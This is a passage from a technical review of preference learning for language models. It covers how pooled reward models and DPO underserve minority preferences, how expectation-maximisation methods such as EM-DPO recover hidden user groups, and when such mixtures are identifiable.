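The minority-tuned model predicts the minority about as well as the pooled model predicts the majority, so the minority's choices were no harder to learn. On the minority, the pooled model scores 30 points lower than the minority-tuned model in one population and 51 points lower in the other. These gaps somewhat overstate the effect of pooling, because the minority-tuned model also receives each user's identity and past choices, which the pooled model lacks. With this information but before the extra training on minority data, the model reached 70.3 and 69.7 per cent on the minority. Supplying users' identities and past choices therefore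 closes a good part of the gap even when the majority dominates the training data.

### Tastes that do not conflict

In Chakraborty and colleagues' other 2024 experiment, the film-review case, 80 per cent of the comparisons rewarded positive sentiment and 20 per cent rewarded brevity. No people took part. The researchers used a sentiment classifier to generate the majority's choices and a length count to generate the minority's. They then fitted one GPT-2 reward model to all the comparisons and used it to train a GPT-2 language model.

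The earlier calculation for this case predicts that pooling will weaken the effect of the minority's preference for short reviews but not reverse it. With so little noise in the choices, a positive review is chosen over a negative one of the same length in 90 per cent of comparisons, and a short review is chosen over a long one of the same tone in 60 per cent. The best reward function then gives about 2.3 to positive tone and 0.6 to brevity, so training should make the reviews shorter.

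Chakraborty and colleagues report that the trained model wrote very positive reviews and "completely ignores" conciseness. A conflict between the two wishes can't explain this, because max-min training of the same model produced reviews that were both positive and short. A likelier explanation is that a 60 to 40 split is a weak signal that a small reward model may miss next to a 90 to 10 split. Their description also fits weak dilution, since they call the reviews more verbose than desired, which would be true if the reviews had become a little shorter but not as short as the minority wanted. The experiment is a reason to expect heavier dilution in practice than the formula gives, but it used one small model from 2019 and an artificial length rule, so it is weak evidence that minorities are generally ignored.

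### Reward margins and generated opinions

DPO has no separate reward model to test, so *No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tracked its implied rewards during training. This too is early evidence, from December 2024. The researchers used data for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions with the share of people in each country who gave each answer. GPT-3.5 turned the questions into chat prompts and wrote a response for every answer. The researchers then built comparisons in which each opinion was the chosen one as often as people in the country had held it, and picked the rejected opinion at random.

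In this experiment, a minority is the least common answer to a question rather than a fixed group of people, so someone can hold the rarest opinion on trade and the most common one on climate.

The reward margin is the implied reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. As Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and Pythia-2.8B, the margin rose on test examples whose chosen response expressed the most common opinion. The margin stayed negative and kept falling on examples whose chosen response expressed the least common opinion.

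A model that fits these data correctly has a negative margin on comparisons that the rarer opinion wins. On one question, about the European Union's response to climate change, 56 per cent answered "somewhat good job" and 8 per cent "very bad job". When those two responses are compared, the common one wins seven times out of eight. A model that fits the data gives the common response a reward higher by log 7, or about 1.95, so its margin is −1.95 on every comparison that the rare response wins. The falling margins therefore result from the averaging and don't measure how often the trained model will express the rare opinion.

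The damage to minorities is clear in the opinions the models generate. Before DPO, the models went through supervised fine-tuning, which trained them to imitate the chosen responses and so to produce each opinion roughly in proportion to how common it was. DPO then multiplies those probabilities by exp(reward/β), so it counts popularity a second time. For the climate question, if the fine-tuned model had matched the survey exactly, DPO with β = 1 would turn the shares of 56 and 8 per cent into about 81 and 2 per cent.

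Yao and colleagues measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between the models' opinions and the survey, which is zero when the two match. DPO increased it for both models in all three countries. For GPT-2 Large it rose from 0.26–0.30 to 0.37–0.48, and for Pythia-2.8B from 0.12–0.14 to 0.33–0.39.

Their remedy, group distributional preference optimisation, trains the model to first pick an opinion, with probabilities that match the survey, and then write a response that expresses it. This reduced the distance to about 0.19 for GPT-2 Large and below 0.09 for Pythia-2.8B, and margins rose on both common and rare opinions. However, the method needs data in which the opinion behind each choice is explicit.

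### Real annotators

Simulated users disagree much more than the annotators in ordinary datasets, or at least disagree in different places. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this disagreement in three datasets, including P-SOUPS, the source of the opposing tastes that Chakraborty and colleagues used, and TL;DR, which contains human judgements of summaries of Reddit posts.

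| Dataset | Judges | Pairs with any dissent | Pairs where at least 30% dissent | Each judge's agreement with the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated users | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR | 5 people | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

Dong and colleagues then compared a single reward model with several personalised ones, all built on LLaMA-2-7B. In Personal-LLM, one of the eight simulated users agrees with the majority vote only 33 per cent of the time. The single model failed to capture this user's preferences, while a separate reward model for each user preserved them. On TL;DR, separate models brought almost no benefit, and all methods performed about equally well except one that retrieves a person's past choices and puts them in the prompt. That method did badly on every dataset.

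This is close to a null result on real people, but the sample is narrow. Dong and colleagues kept the five most prolific annotators, and five people are unlikely to include anyone with a rare taste. The agreement figures are also inflated, because each person's vote counts towards the majority it is compared with. If all five judged every pair by tossing a coin, each would still agree with the majority 69 per cent of the time.

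PRISM is a harder test, with 1,500 participants from many countries. In *PEBS* (2026), a Qwen2.5 reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on pooled PRISM comparisons, correctly predicts 64 per cent of the choices of 278 people who were not in its training data. A version with 0.5 billion parameters does only about three points worse. At this level of accuracy, the pooled model does not predict people's choices very well in general, which limits how much better it can serve a majority than a minority.

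*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tunes two general reward models on PRISM comparisons from one country at a time. It then tests the original and tuned versions of each model on other people from that country.

| Country | OpenAssistant, general | OpenAssistant, tuned | Tülu 3, general | Tülu 3, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% | 63.6% | 63.6% |
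| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% | 63.4% | 61.5% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% | 61.6% | 65.7% |
| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% | 66.2% | 65.0% |
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% | 51.6% | 52.2% |
| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% | 62.7% | 62.5% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% | 68.8% | 69.6% |
| Average | 58.6% | 62.1% | 62.6% | 62.9% |

National data raise accuracy by 3.6 points on average with the older and smaller OpenAssistant model. With Tülu 3 the average gain is 0.3 points, and accuracy stays the same or falls in four of the seven countries. So a better general model predicts these national groups' preferences almost as well as a model tuned for them.

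Even the 3.6 points may not reflect national taste. Neither general model had been fitted to PRISM, so tuning on any country's data also fitted it to PRISM conversations in general. Oh and colleagues did not tune on an equal amount of data from other countries, which would have separated the two effects. Their results on individual pairs also suggest that much of the disagreement is not shared within a country. The tuned versions were right on only 27 per cent of the pairs that the general OpenAssistant model got wrong. This corrected about 11 per cent of all pairs, but overall accuracy rose by less than 4 points, so tuning must have introduced errors on nearly 8 per cent that had been right.

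The null result for Tülu 3 also has weaknesses. Oh and colleagues included countries with little more than 20 participants and kept 15 per cent of people for testing, so the smallest test groups may have only three or four members. They also acknowledge that countries are crude groups. A minority within Chile could lose a great deal without moving the Chilean average.

Grouping people by preference avoids that problem. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes a personalised reward model tested on clusters of PRISM users that vary widely in size. Its accuracy is 65.3 per cent averaged over comparisons and 65.2 per cent averaged over clusters, so people in small clusters fare no worse on the whole. But the model adapts to each user, so this result doesn't show how small clusters would fare under pooled training.

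*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) reports a related null result for models that act as judges. It gave each model a demographic profile and checked whether the model's judgements moved closer to that group's. The profile helped five of 12 instruction-tuned models, made no difference to two and hurt five. But 10 of 11 base models, which had not gone through instruction tuning, did move closer. The profiles therefore carry some information about how the groups differ on these tasks, and the tuned models mostly fail to use it.

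For generated text, the closest measurement on real annotators compares models trained on different pools of people. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) trained Llama models with DPO on all of PRISM, and separately on feedback from 145 participants chosen by lottery to match US adults in age, religion, education and four other traits. They judged the models' behaviour by 75 principles drawn up by a representative US panel. The model trained on the 145 ranked first under all six methods of combining the results. Training on everyone but giving more weight to under-represented people also beat ordinary pooled training, and the differences grew with model size.

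The mix of annotators affects what a model writes, enough for a tenth of the participants to provide better training data than all of them. But both of Sana and colleagues' methods also give each person the same influence within the panel or weighting scheme, however many comparisons they made. Ordinary DPO doesn't, so some of the improvement may come from that difference. The models were also judged against the US public as a whole, so the ranking doesn't show how any particular minority fared.

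### Losses that arise before pooling

People can lose out even when their feedback isn't pooled with anyone else's. Zhang and colleagues gave the prompts from their five-country survey to 21 language models and had GPT-4o rate the answers on the same two scales of values. In English, all 21 models tended to give secular and self-expressive answers, and their scores matched those of only 41 per cent of participants, so most were left out. In 60 to 80 per cent of cases, four answers sampled from the same model included no traditional or security-minded ones.

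The effect also appears in preference data. Zhang and colleagues tried to steer models towards one value at a time using the answers in PRISM, and all four standard methods they tested, including DPO, worked poorly. The methods worked much better when the answers came from one model that was asked for four responses representing diverse values. Since each run had a single target, averaging over groups can't explain the poor results.

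The losses on PRISM may be small because Chilean and Canadian participants have similar tastes, or because the answers they saw varied too little to reveal a difference.

### When the loss is large, small or absent

A simple calculation connects the simulated and the human results. Suppose that the reward model always follows the majority, and that it predicts a person's choice with accuracy a on pairs where that person shares the majority's taste. On pairs where the minority wants the opposite, its accuracy for the minority is 1 − a. If those pairs make up a fraction d of the total, the minority's accuracy is (1 − d)a + d(1 − a), so

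minority's loss = d(2a − 1).

The loss is therefore large only if the groups disagree often and people choose consistently enough for the model to predict them. Solving for d gives how much disagreement each result implies. In the table, the loss for simulated users is the gap between majority and minority under the pooled model. For real annotators, it is the gain from tuning on national data.

| Experiment | Judges | Accuracy a | Loss in points | Implied disagreement d |
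|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, DSP | Simulated | 79% | 47 | 82% of pairs |
| Chakraborty and colleagues, 10:1 | GPT-4 | 72% | 30 | 69% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Personal-LLM | Simulated | 88% | 31 | 41% |
| Oh and colleagues, OpenAssistant | People | 62% | 3.6 | 15% |
| Oh and colleagues, Tülu 3 | People | 63% | 0.3 | 1% |

The values of d are rough, since the calculation assumes that both groups are equally predictable and that the model follows the majority's preferences wherever the groups disagree. They still show how much disagreement a noisy test can miss. At the 64 per cent accuracy of the pooled PRISM model, a group that wants the opposite of the majority on one pair in ten loses only 2.8 percentage points of accuracy, which a test on a handful of people cannot detect. If the model were 88 per cent accurate, the same group would lose 7.6 points.

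Groups that want the same answers lose nothing when their feedback is pooled, even if they differ in other ways. Losses can also be small outside chat data. On survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA, one pooled model nearly matched models trained with the true group labels.

Accuracy can still understate how much a minority loses once the language model is trained. A group that loses 2.8 points on average could get the wrong answer almost every time on the tenth of prompts where it disagrees, because a small β makes the model almost always give the answer with the higher reward, even when the reward gap is modest. Checking this would require comparing generated answers on the disputed prompts separately for each group, which none of these studies of real annotators did.

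## How does expectation-maximisation find groups without labels?

A developer who knew each person's group could easily train a model on each group's comparisons, and one who had the models could easily assign each person to the group whose model best predicts their choices. Developers can use expectation-maximisation (EM) when they have neither the groups nor the models. EM starts with a guess at the models, uses them to estimate each person's group, refits the models to those estimates, and repeats the last two steps until little changes.

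### The likelihood when membership is hidden

Let Lᵢₖ be the probability that a member of group k would make exactly the choices that person i made. The mixture model assumes that, within a group, one choice doesn't influence the next, so Lᵢₖ is a product with one factor per comparison. Since the developer doesn't know the person's group, the probability of their choices is a sum over all groups, weighted by the group shares. For the whole file this gives

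log-likelihood = Σᵢ log(η₁Lᵢ₁ + … + η_K Lᵢ_K).

Expectation-maximisation looks for the shares and models that make the observed choices as probable as possible, which is also how developers fit an ordinary reward model. The sum over groups inside the logarithm makes this difficult. If the groups were known, only one term would remain for each person, the logarithm would turn the product into a sum, and the developer could fit each group's model separately with the usual loss. Because the groups are hidden, the best model for one group depends on which people the other groups already account for.

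The function also has more than one peak. Swapping the names of two groups leaves the likelihood unchanged, so every solution has an equally likely counterpart. Averaging the two solutions makes the groups identical, which usually fits worse than either solution. *RE-PO* (2025) gives the same reason for using EM in a related method, where the hidden variable is whether a label is correct. Direct maximisation is feasible there, but the problem is coupled and non-convex.

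### The E-step: who probably belongs where

The E-step (for "expectation") holds the shares and models fixed and applies Bayes' theorem to each person. The membership probability of person i for group k is

γᵢₖ = ηₖLᵢₖ / (η₁Lᵢ₁ + … + η_K Lᵢ_K).

This example uses a less sharply divided population than the earlier ones. The majority has a share of 0.8 and chooses the long answer with probability 0.8. The minority has a share of 0.2 and chooses it with probability 0.3. Somebody makes one comparison and chooses the short answer. Multiplying each group's share by its probability of choosing the short answer gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the majority and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for the minority. The probability that this person belongs to the minority is therefore 0.14/0.30, or 47 per cent. It is slightly below half because minority members are 3.5 times as likely to choose the short answer, but the majority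 is four times as large.

With four comparisons of this kind, the estimates spread out:

| Short answers chosen, out of four | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of belonging to the minority | 0.5% | 4% | 30% | 80% | 97% |

After a single comparison, a person is more likely to belong to the majority whichever option they chose, so EM counts every minority member mainly with the majority. On average, EM gives true minority members a 35 per cent probability of belonging to their own group after one comparison and 65 per cent after four.

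Smaller groups need more data per person. In this example, a typical comparison by a minority member multiplies the odds that they belong to the minority by about 1.8. The odds start at 1 to 4, so two or three comparisons make them even. If the minority made up only 2 per cent of people, the odds would start at 1 to 49, and making them even would take almost seven comparisons.

The formula uses only people's choices, not which prompts they saw. Chidambaram and colleagues justify this by assuming that prompts reach people at random, in which case the prompts' probabilities cancel out of the fraction. The assumption is doubtful where people write their own prompts, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, because what someone asks about may also be evidence of their group.

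### The M-step: refitting the groups

The M-step (for "maximisation") holds the membership probabilities fixed and updates everything else. A group's new share is the average membership probability over all n people:

new ηₖ = (γ₁ₖ + … + γₙₖ)/n.

The group shares ηₖ maximise Σₖ wₖ log ηₖ, where wₖ is the sum of everyone's membership probabilities for group k and the shares must add up to one. At the maximum, wₖ/ηₖ is the same for every group. Since the wₖ add up to n, each share is ηₖ = wₖ/n.

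Each group's model is then fitted to everybody's comparisons, with each person weighted by their membership probability. The new model for group k maximises

γ₁ₖ log L₁ₖ + … + γₙₖ log Lₙₖ.

Someone who chose three short answers out of four counts with weight 0.8 towards the minority's model and 0.2 towards the majority's.

The table shows how EM proceeds in the example when an unlimited number of people make four comparisons each. EM starts by guessing that the two groups are the same size, and that one chooses the long answer 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent.

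| | Share of group 2 | Group 1 chooses long | Group 2 chooses long | Average log-likelihood per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 60% | 40% | −2.706 |
| After 1 round | 36% | 79% | 54% | −2.389 |
| After 5 rounds | 34% | 84% | 43% | −2.359 |
| True values | 20% | 80% | 30% | −2.353 |

After five rounds the likelihood has almost reached its maximum, but the estimated minority group is still far too large and too similar to the majority, and correcting this would take many more rounds. A developer who stops when the likelihood levels off may therefore get a model that fits the data well but describes the smaller group poorly. Progress is slow because four comparisons per person leave most memberships uncertain. With dozens of comparisons per person, most memberships in this example would be nearly certain and EM would need only a few rounds.

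### Why the likelihood never falls

EM works with a lower bound on the log-likelihood that is easier to maximise. For any weights γᵢₖ that add up to one for each person,

log(Σₖ ηₖLᵢₖ) ≥ Σₖ γᵢₖ log(ηₖLᵢₖ/γᵢₖ).

This is Jensen's inequality. The logarithm curves downwards, so the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The two sides are equal when the weights are the membership probabilities from the E-step, because ηₖLᵢₖ/γᵢₖ is then the same number for every group.

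We can check this with the person who chose one short answer. The log-likelihood of that choice is log 0.30, or −1.20. The bound is also −1.20 when the weights are the membership probabilities, 53 and 47 per cent, but it drops to −1.36 with weights of 80 and 20 per cent.

Each round therefore begins by raising the bound until it touches the log-likelihood. The M-step then changes the shares and models to raise the bound further. The log-likelihood can't lie below the bound, so it rises by at least as much. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) cites this steady improvement as an advantage of EM over gradient-based methods, which don't guarantee it.

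The M-step only has to raise the bound, not find the best models. Engonopoulos, Teichmann and Koller (2018) relied on this in *Discovering User Groups for Natural Language Generation*, where they used EM to group people by how they describe objects or understand descriptions. Their optimiser took only a few steps per round, since there is little point in fitting models precisely to early group assignments that are probably wrong.

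The guarantee is weaker in practice for language models because training uses small random batches of comparisons, and a step that improves the fit on one batch can lower the bound for the whole dataset. Even with exact steps, EM may stop at a solution that is only locally optimal. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that it can settle at a saddle point and that its result depends on where it starts.

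### EM before language models

Dempster, Laird and Rubin gave EM its name and general form in 1977. Economists and psychologists have long used mixtures of a few types, often called latent-class models, to approximate preferences that vary continuously. In 2008, Gormley and Murphy applied mixture models to ranked ballots from Irish elections to look for voting blocs. Like preference data for language models, a ranked ballot shows which options someone prefers but not which group they belong to.

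Engonopoulos and colleagues brought the idea to text generation, and two of their experiments used records of real people. In the first, 63 people each described a target object in ten scenes, and the model had to predict whether a description would mention the object's position relative to another object. Earlier researchers had noticed two clear types of people in these data: those who always mentioned such a relation and those who never did.

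The researchers tested the model on people who were not in the training data and updated each person's membership probabilities after every description. With two or more groups, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.69 and 0.76. A model without groups scored 0.22, or 0.23 with age and gender added. But the models without groups also did not use a person's earlier descriptions, so some of the gain may come from that history. A model that used the history but had no groups would have been a fairer comparison.

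The second experiment used records of players following instructions in a virtual environment. The model with six groups correctly predicted which object a player would take an instruction to mean in 72.78 per cent of cases, against 72.70 per cent for the model without groups. One group had a share of 81 per cent. Engonopoulos and colleagues suspected that their features could not express how the players differed. To check, they altered the data so that half the players always chose the most visually prominent object and the other half the least prominent. Using two groups then raised accuracy from 28.6 to 62.3 per cent. So EM can find a difference only if the groups' models can represent it.

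### Soft and hard assignment

Two algorithms apply EM to preference data for language models. They differ in whether a person can belong partly to several groups.

EM-DPO, which Chidambaram and colleagues first described in 2024 and published in revised form in 2026, uses soft assignment and trains K copies of the reference model, one for each group. In the E-step, the algorithm computes the probability of each choice from copy k's implied reward, β log(πₖ/π₀), and multiplies these probabilities over all of a person's comparisons. The M-step is ordinary DPO, with each comparison weighted by the person's probability of belonging to group k. The same procedure works for three-way comparisons if the probability of the chosen answer is computed from all three implied rewards. The output is K language models and each person's membership probabilities.

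The printed algorithm omits β from the prediction formula, although the derivation includes it. The omission matters because, for a given set of models, a smaller β pulls every predicted probability towards one half, which makes the memberships less certain.

The clustering algorithm in MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, uses hard assignment without group shares. It places each person wholly in the group whose reward model gives their choices the highest probability Lᵢₖ, then refits each reward model on the people assigned to it.

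In the example, someone who chose one short answer counts 47 per cent towards the minority under EM-DPO's soft rule, but 100 per cent under the hard rule, because 0.7 is more than 0.2. Someone who chose three short answers out of four counts 80 per cent under the soft rule and 100 per cent under the hard one. With two short answers out of four, the person counts only 30 per cent under the soft rule but still 100 per cent under the hard one.

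These differences add up over a population. The next table shows whether each rule stays at the true values when it starts there, given an unlimited number of people with four comparisons each. The last row is a variant that multiplies each group's likelihood by the group's share before choosing the likelier group.

| Rule | Share of the minority | Majority chooses long | Minority chooses long |
|---|---|---|---|
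| True values | 20% | 80% | 30% |
| Soft, with shares | 20% | 80% | 30% |
| Hard, without shares | 33% | 87% | 35% |
| Hard, with shares | 15% | 80% | 17% |

Soft assignment stays at the true values because its errors cancel. Some majority members count partly towards the minority, and vice versa, in the proportions the mixture model predicts. Both hard rules move away from the true values and settle on wrong ones, however many people take part. Each round of a hard rule is guaranteed to raise the probability of the choices given the assignments, but that probability differs from the likelihood and peaks at different values. This supports Chidambaram and colleagues' claim that soft EM has better theoretical guarantees than hard clustering.

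Ignoring the shares also helps identify minority members. At the true values, the hard rule without shares puts 92 per cent of them in the minority group, compared with 65 per cent if everyone goes to the group with the higher membership probability. But it also puts 18 per cent of the majority in the minority group, where they make up 44 per cent of the members. If the true minority were 2 per cent of people, about nine in ten members of the group would belong to the majority, and the reward model fitted to the group would mostly reflect the majority's choices.

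The difference between the rules shrinks as people make more comparisons. The evidence from each person's choices then outweighs the group shares, and their membership probabilities approach 0 or 1. This difference matters most for small groups whose members have each judged only a few pairs.

### Tests of hard assignment

Chakraborty and colleagues tested their algorithm on three pairs of groups simulated by GPT-4. In the first pair, one group wanted answers that an elementary school pupil could understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. In the second, one group wanted concise answers and the other wanted very informative ones. In the third, one group wanted friendly and funny answers and the other wanted unfriendly ones. Each test had 60 training users, 30 from each group. By the end of the fourth round, the algorithm had placed every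 user in the correct group, and the researchers report similarly good results for all three pairs.

This shows that hard assignment works when tastes are sharply opposed and there are exactly as many models as groups. It doesn't show that the algorithm can find a minority, because the two groups were equal in size. With equal groups, leaving out the shares makes no difference, and the hard rule's main weakness can't appear. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the ratio between groups, up to 10 to 1, only when testing a single pooled reward model.

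Aouad and colleagues tested the same algorithm with less information. They drew 4,000 simulated users from 200 artificial personas, which did not fall into a few ready-made groups, and gave each user five comparisons. They then measured how closely the fitted rewards matched the population's average preferences. Two groups did better than one pooled model, but results got worse with three or five. They suggest that splitting the users left too little data for each group, or that EM had settled on a poor solution. The modest gain from two groups suggests that clustering can help even if the groups are only approximations, but the test did not measure how well any small group fared.

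In *MoPLEx*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran both MaxMin-RLHF's algorithm and EM-DPO as baselines for their own method. They fine-tuned a model with 0.6 billion parameters on two datasets with known true clusters. The clusters were four criteria for ranking answers, such as helpfulness and honesty, in UltraFeedback, and 12 demographic profiles in Persona.

| | UltraFeedback, 4 clusters | Persona, 12 clusters |
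|---|---|---|
| Correctly clustered, MaxMin-RLHF | 27.2% | 18.4% |
| Correctly clustered, EM-DPO | 26.9% | 18.3% |
| Pairs ranked correctly, MaxMin-RLHF | 60.6% | 49.8% |
| Pairs ranked correctly, EM-DPO | 59.3% | 49.6% |
| Pairs ranked correctly, one pooled DPO model | 58.2% | 57.7% |

The clustering is about as good as random assignment, which would match the true profiles 25 per cent of the time with four clusters and 8 per cent with 12. However, Li and colleagues matched the clusters to the profiles in whichever way produced the most agreement, and a rough calculation suggests that, on a test set of 258 comparisons, this would raise the figure for 12 random clusters to about 18 per cent. On Persona, the failed clustering also made the rankings worse, with both methods ranking pairs no better than chance and about 8 points less accurately than the pooled model.

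But Li and colleagues assigned each ranking to a cluster separately, without linking rankings from the same source. Both algorithms are designed to combine all of a person's comparisons, which they could not do in this test. The results are a fair guide to what happens when each person supplies a single judgement, but little guide to what happens with dozens of comparisons per person.

### EM-DPO on survey opinions

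Chidambaram and colleagues' own main test does link each user's choices. It uses survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA and simulated users from four countries, which serve as the hidden groups: Britain (15 per cent of users), Indonesia (20), Mexico (30) and Pakistan (35). As in Yao and colleagues' experiment, the chosen answers follow each country's survey results and the rejected ones are random. A simulated Mexican user, for example, has an 84 per cent chance of supporting the use of the army against drug traffickers.

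GPT-4 rephrased each question ten times, giving 11 versions including the original. The researchers used eight versions for training and kept three for validation and testing. They created 1,500 training users with 32 questions each, for 48,000 comparisons in total, and another 400 users for testing. They then ran five rounds of EM-DPO, with K = 4 and β = 0.1, on Mistral 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

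They compared the result with three alternatives. Pooled DPO trained one model on everyone's feedback. True-label DPO trained one model per country using the real labels. Cluster DPO sorted users into two clusters by the average content of the answers they had chosen, then trained a model on each. Each cell in the table gives the reward margin between chosen and rejected answers, then accuracy.

| Method | Britain (15%) | Indonesia (20%) | Mexico (30%) | Pakistan (35%) |
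|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-label DPO | 0.733 / 70.3% | 1.302 / 74.0% | 1.233 / 73.8% | 1.183 / 77.9% |
| EM-DPO | 0.853 / 71.0% | 1.474 / 71.5% | 1.558 / 74.7% | 1.617 / 76.7% |
| Cluster DPO | 0.750 / 70.2% | 1.228 / 71.8% | 1.307 / 74.7% | 1.163 / 76.5% |
| Pooled DPO | 0.613 / 68.1% | 1.139 / 73.2% | 1.187 / 75.4% | 1.187 / 75.4% |

EM-DPO is hardly more accurate than pooled training. Its unweighted average accuracy over the four countries is 73.5 per cent, against 73.0 for the pooled model. Using the true group labels raises the average only to 74.0, so knowing the groups could help little. Britain, the smallest group, gains 2.9 points from EM-DPO, while Indonesia, the second smallest, loses 1.7. The settings list 256 evaluation examples. If each accuracy figure is based on that many, its standard error is nearly 3 points, and none of these differences is clear.

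The average margins differ more, at 1.38 for EM-DPO, 1.11 for true-label DPO and 1.03 for the pooled model. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO may have found structure within the countries that the labels miss. This seems unlikely, because simulated users from the same country all draw their answers from the same distribution, so any finer groups would be accidental.

A more likely explanation is that the EM-DPO models trained for longer. The settings specify one pass through the data per training run and five rounds of EM. If each round continued training the models from the previous round, the EM-DPO models trained on the data five times. Further training tends to widen the gaps between implied rewards even when it doesn't change which answer scores higher, so it would raise the margins and leave accuracy almost unchanged, as in the table.

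The scoring also favours methods that produce several models. For each country, the researchers reported results from the model with the highest average margin on that country's evaluation data. EM-DPO has four models to pick from and pooled DPO has only one, so EM-DPO could score higher partly by luck. The metric also assumes that each user gets the best model for their country, which a developer without group labels could not ensure from the start.

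The table also doesn't show whether EM-DPO identified the four countries as separate groups, because one model could be the best for two of them. Chidambaram and colleagues do not report how many users were grouped with others from their own country. In their second experiment, on simulated personalities, each user made only one choice, which raises the separate problem of whether the data could reveal the groups at all.

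### What it costs as K grows

Chidambaram and colleagues state that EM-DPO's memory use grows in proportion to the number of groups, K, and that its computing time grows at least as fast, since more groups may need more rounds. Four copies of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 56 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, not counting the extra memory needed for training. If the copies don't share parameters, the M-step splits into K separate problems, so a developer can save memory by training the copies one at a time.

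The researchers' DPO runs took about 15 minutes on average on eight H100 processors. If that is the time to train one copy for one round, training four copies for five rounds takes 20 runs, or about five hours, compared with one run for pooled training.

Soft assignment takes more compute than hard assignment because every comparison is used to train all K models, even where its weight is close to zero. Each round therefore takes about K times as much compute as a pass of pooled training. With hard assignment, each comparison is used to train only one model, so the M-step takes about as much compute as pooled training, however large K is. The compute for the E-step grows with K in both cases, because every model has to score every answer. For example, four models scoring 48,000 comparisons of two answers each produce 384,000 scores per round.

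Li and colleagues reduce the running time and memory needed in two ways. They use one base model for all groups and give each group only its own small set of added parameters, called an adapter. They also compute exact scores for only a few answers to each prompt and estimate the rest from those. With 12 groups, this estimation cut running time and memory by a factor of up to three compared with scoring every answer exactly.

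## When do the data contain enough information to recover the groups?

Expectation-maximisation returns K groups whatever data it gets. They are useful only if no other set of groups would have produced the same data, in which case they are identifiable. Let θ denote each group's share of the population and its rewards. A mixture model is identifiable if no two values of θ give the same probabilities for every possible observation.

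No mixture model strictly passes this test, because swapping the names of two groups changes θ but not the data. Statisticians call this label switching. It is harmless, so solutions that differ only in how the groups are numbered count as the same in the results below.

### Opposite tastes cancel out

Chidambaram and colleagues give a simple case in which the groups are not identifiable. Suppose again that rewards are linear, φ · ψ(x, y), with a taste vector φ for each person. Half the people have the taste vector φ and the other half have its exact opposite, −φ. If Δ is the difference between two answers' features, a randomly drawn person chooses answer 1 with probability

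½ σ(φ · Δ) + ½ σ(−φ · Δ) = ½,

because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). This holds for every pair of answers and every φ. If each person supplies one comparison, a population split between lovers of long and short answers produces the same data as one split over jokes, or one in which everybody tosses a coin. Collecting more comparisons of this kind changes nothing.

Information also goes missing when the two sides are unequal. The function σ(z) − ½ is odd, which means that reversing the sign of z reverses the sign of the result. In every pair, a person with taste −φ therefore cancels out one person with taste φ. If f(φ) is the fraction of people with taste φ, then

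P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) − ½ = Σ [f(φ) − f(−φ)] × [σ(φ · Δ) − ½],

where the sum takes each pair of opposite tastes once. The population enters only through f(φ) − f(−φ), the antisymmetric part of the distribution.

The hundred judges are an example of this. The twenty who like short answers have exactly the opposite taste to the eighty who like long ones, so they cancel out twenty of the eighty. The pooled results are therefore the same as if sixty people liked long answers and forty didn't care about length. That group would also choose long over medium 65 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5) and long over short 74 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5). The forty could also be twenty people who love jokes and twenty who hate them. Single anonymous comparisons are consistent with any share of people who like short answers from zero to 20 per cent, so nobody could use them to show that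 this minority exists.

A series expansion shows what kind of information is lost. For small z,

σ(z) − ½ = z/4 − z³/48 + z⁵/480 − …

With a single feature, the pooled choice probabilities therefore depend on the population averages of φ, φ³, φ⁵ and so on, but not on the average of φ², which measures how widely tastes are spread, so anonymous comparisons don't reveal how much people disagree. They can at best reveal the average taste, and only if some pairs of answers differ by arbitrarily little.

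### Two theorems that seem to conflict

Zhao and Xia (2019) prove in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* that a mixture of two or more Bradley-Terry models is not identifiable from anonymous comparisons, however many replies people compare. In their construction, the groups disagree about only one reply. Suppose that everyone finds nine replies to a prompt equally good, and that a tenth mentions faith. Half the people choose the tenth over any other reply 90 per cent of the time, and the other half choose it 30 per cent of the time. Every pair that includes the tenth reply then splits 60 to 40, and every other pair splits evenly. The data would look the same if the two probabilities were 80 and 40 per cent. The 60 per cent average is not enough to work out the three numbers the developer needs, which are the group share and the two probabilities.

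*On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) contains a theorem that seems to contradict the previous one, but the two are compatible because this one allows exceptions. If there are two groups, anonymous comparisons of every pair among five or more answers determine both groups' rewards and the group shares, except in a set of cases with measure zero. If each possible population is a point in a space with one coordinate per unknown, the exceptions take up no volume, just as a line takes up no area in a plane. A point drawn at random from a smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. This property is called generic identifiability, whereas strict identifiability allows no exceptions.

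The result needs five answers because with fewer, there are more unknowns than probabilities to determine them. With m answers, each of the two groups has m − 1 independent reward gaps, and the share is one more unknown, making 2m − 1 in total. The data give one probability for each pair of answers, and there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs. Four answers therefore give six probabilities for seven unknowns, while five give ten probabilities for nine unknowns.

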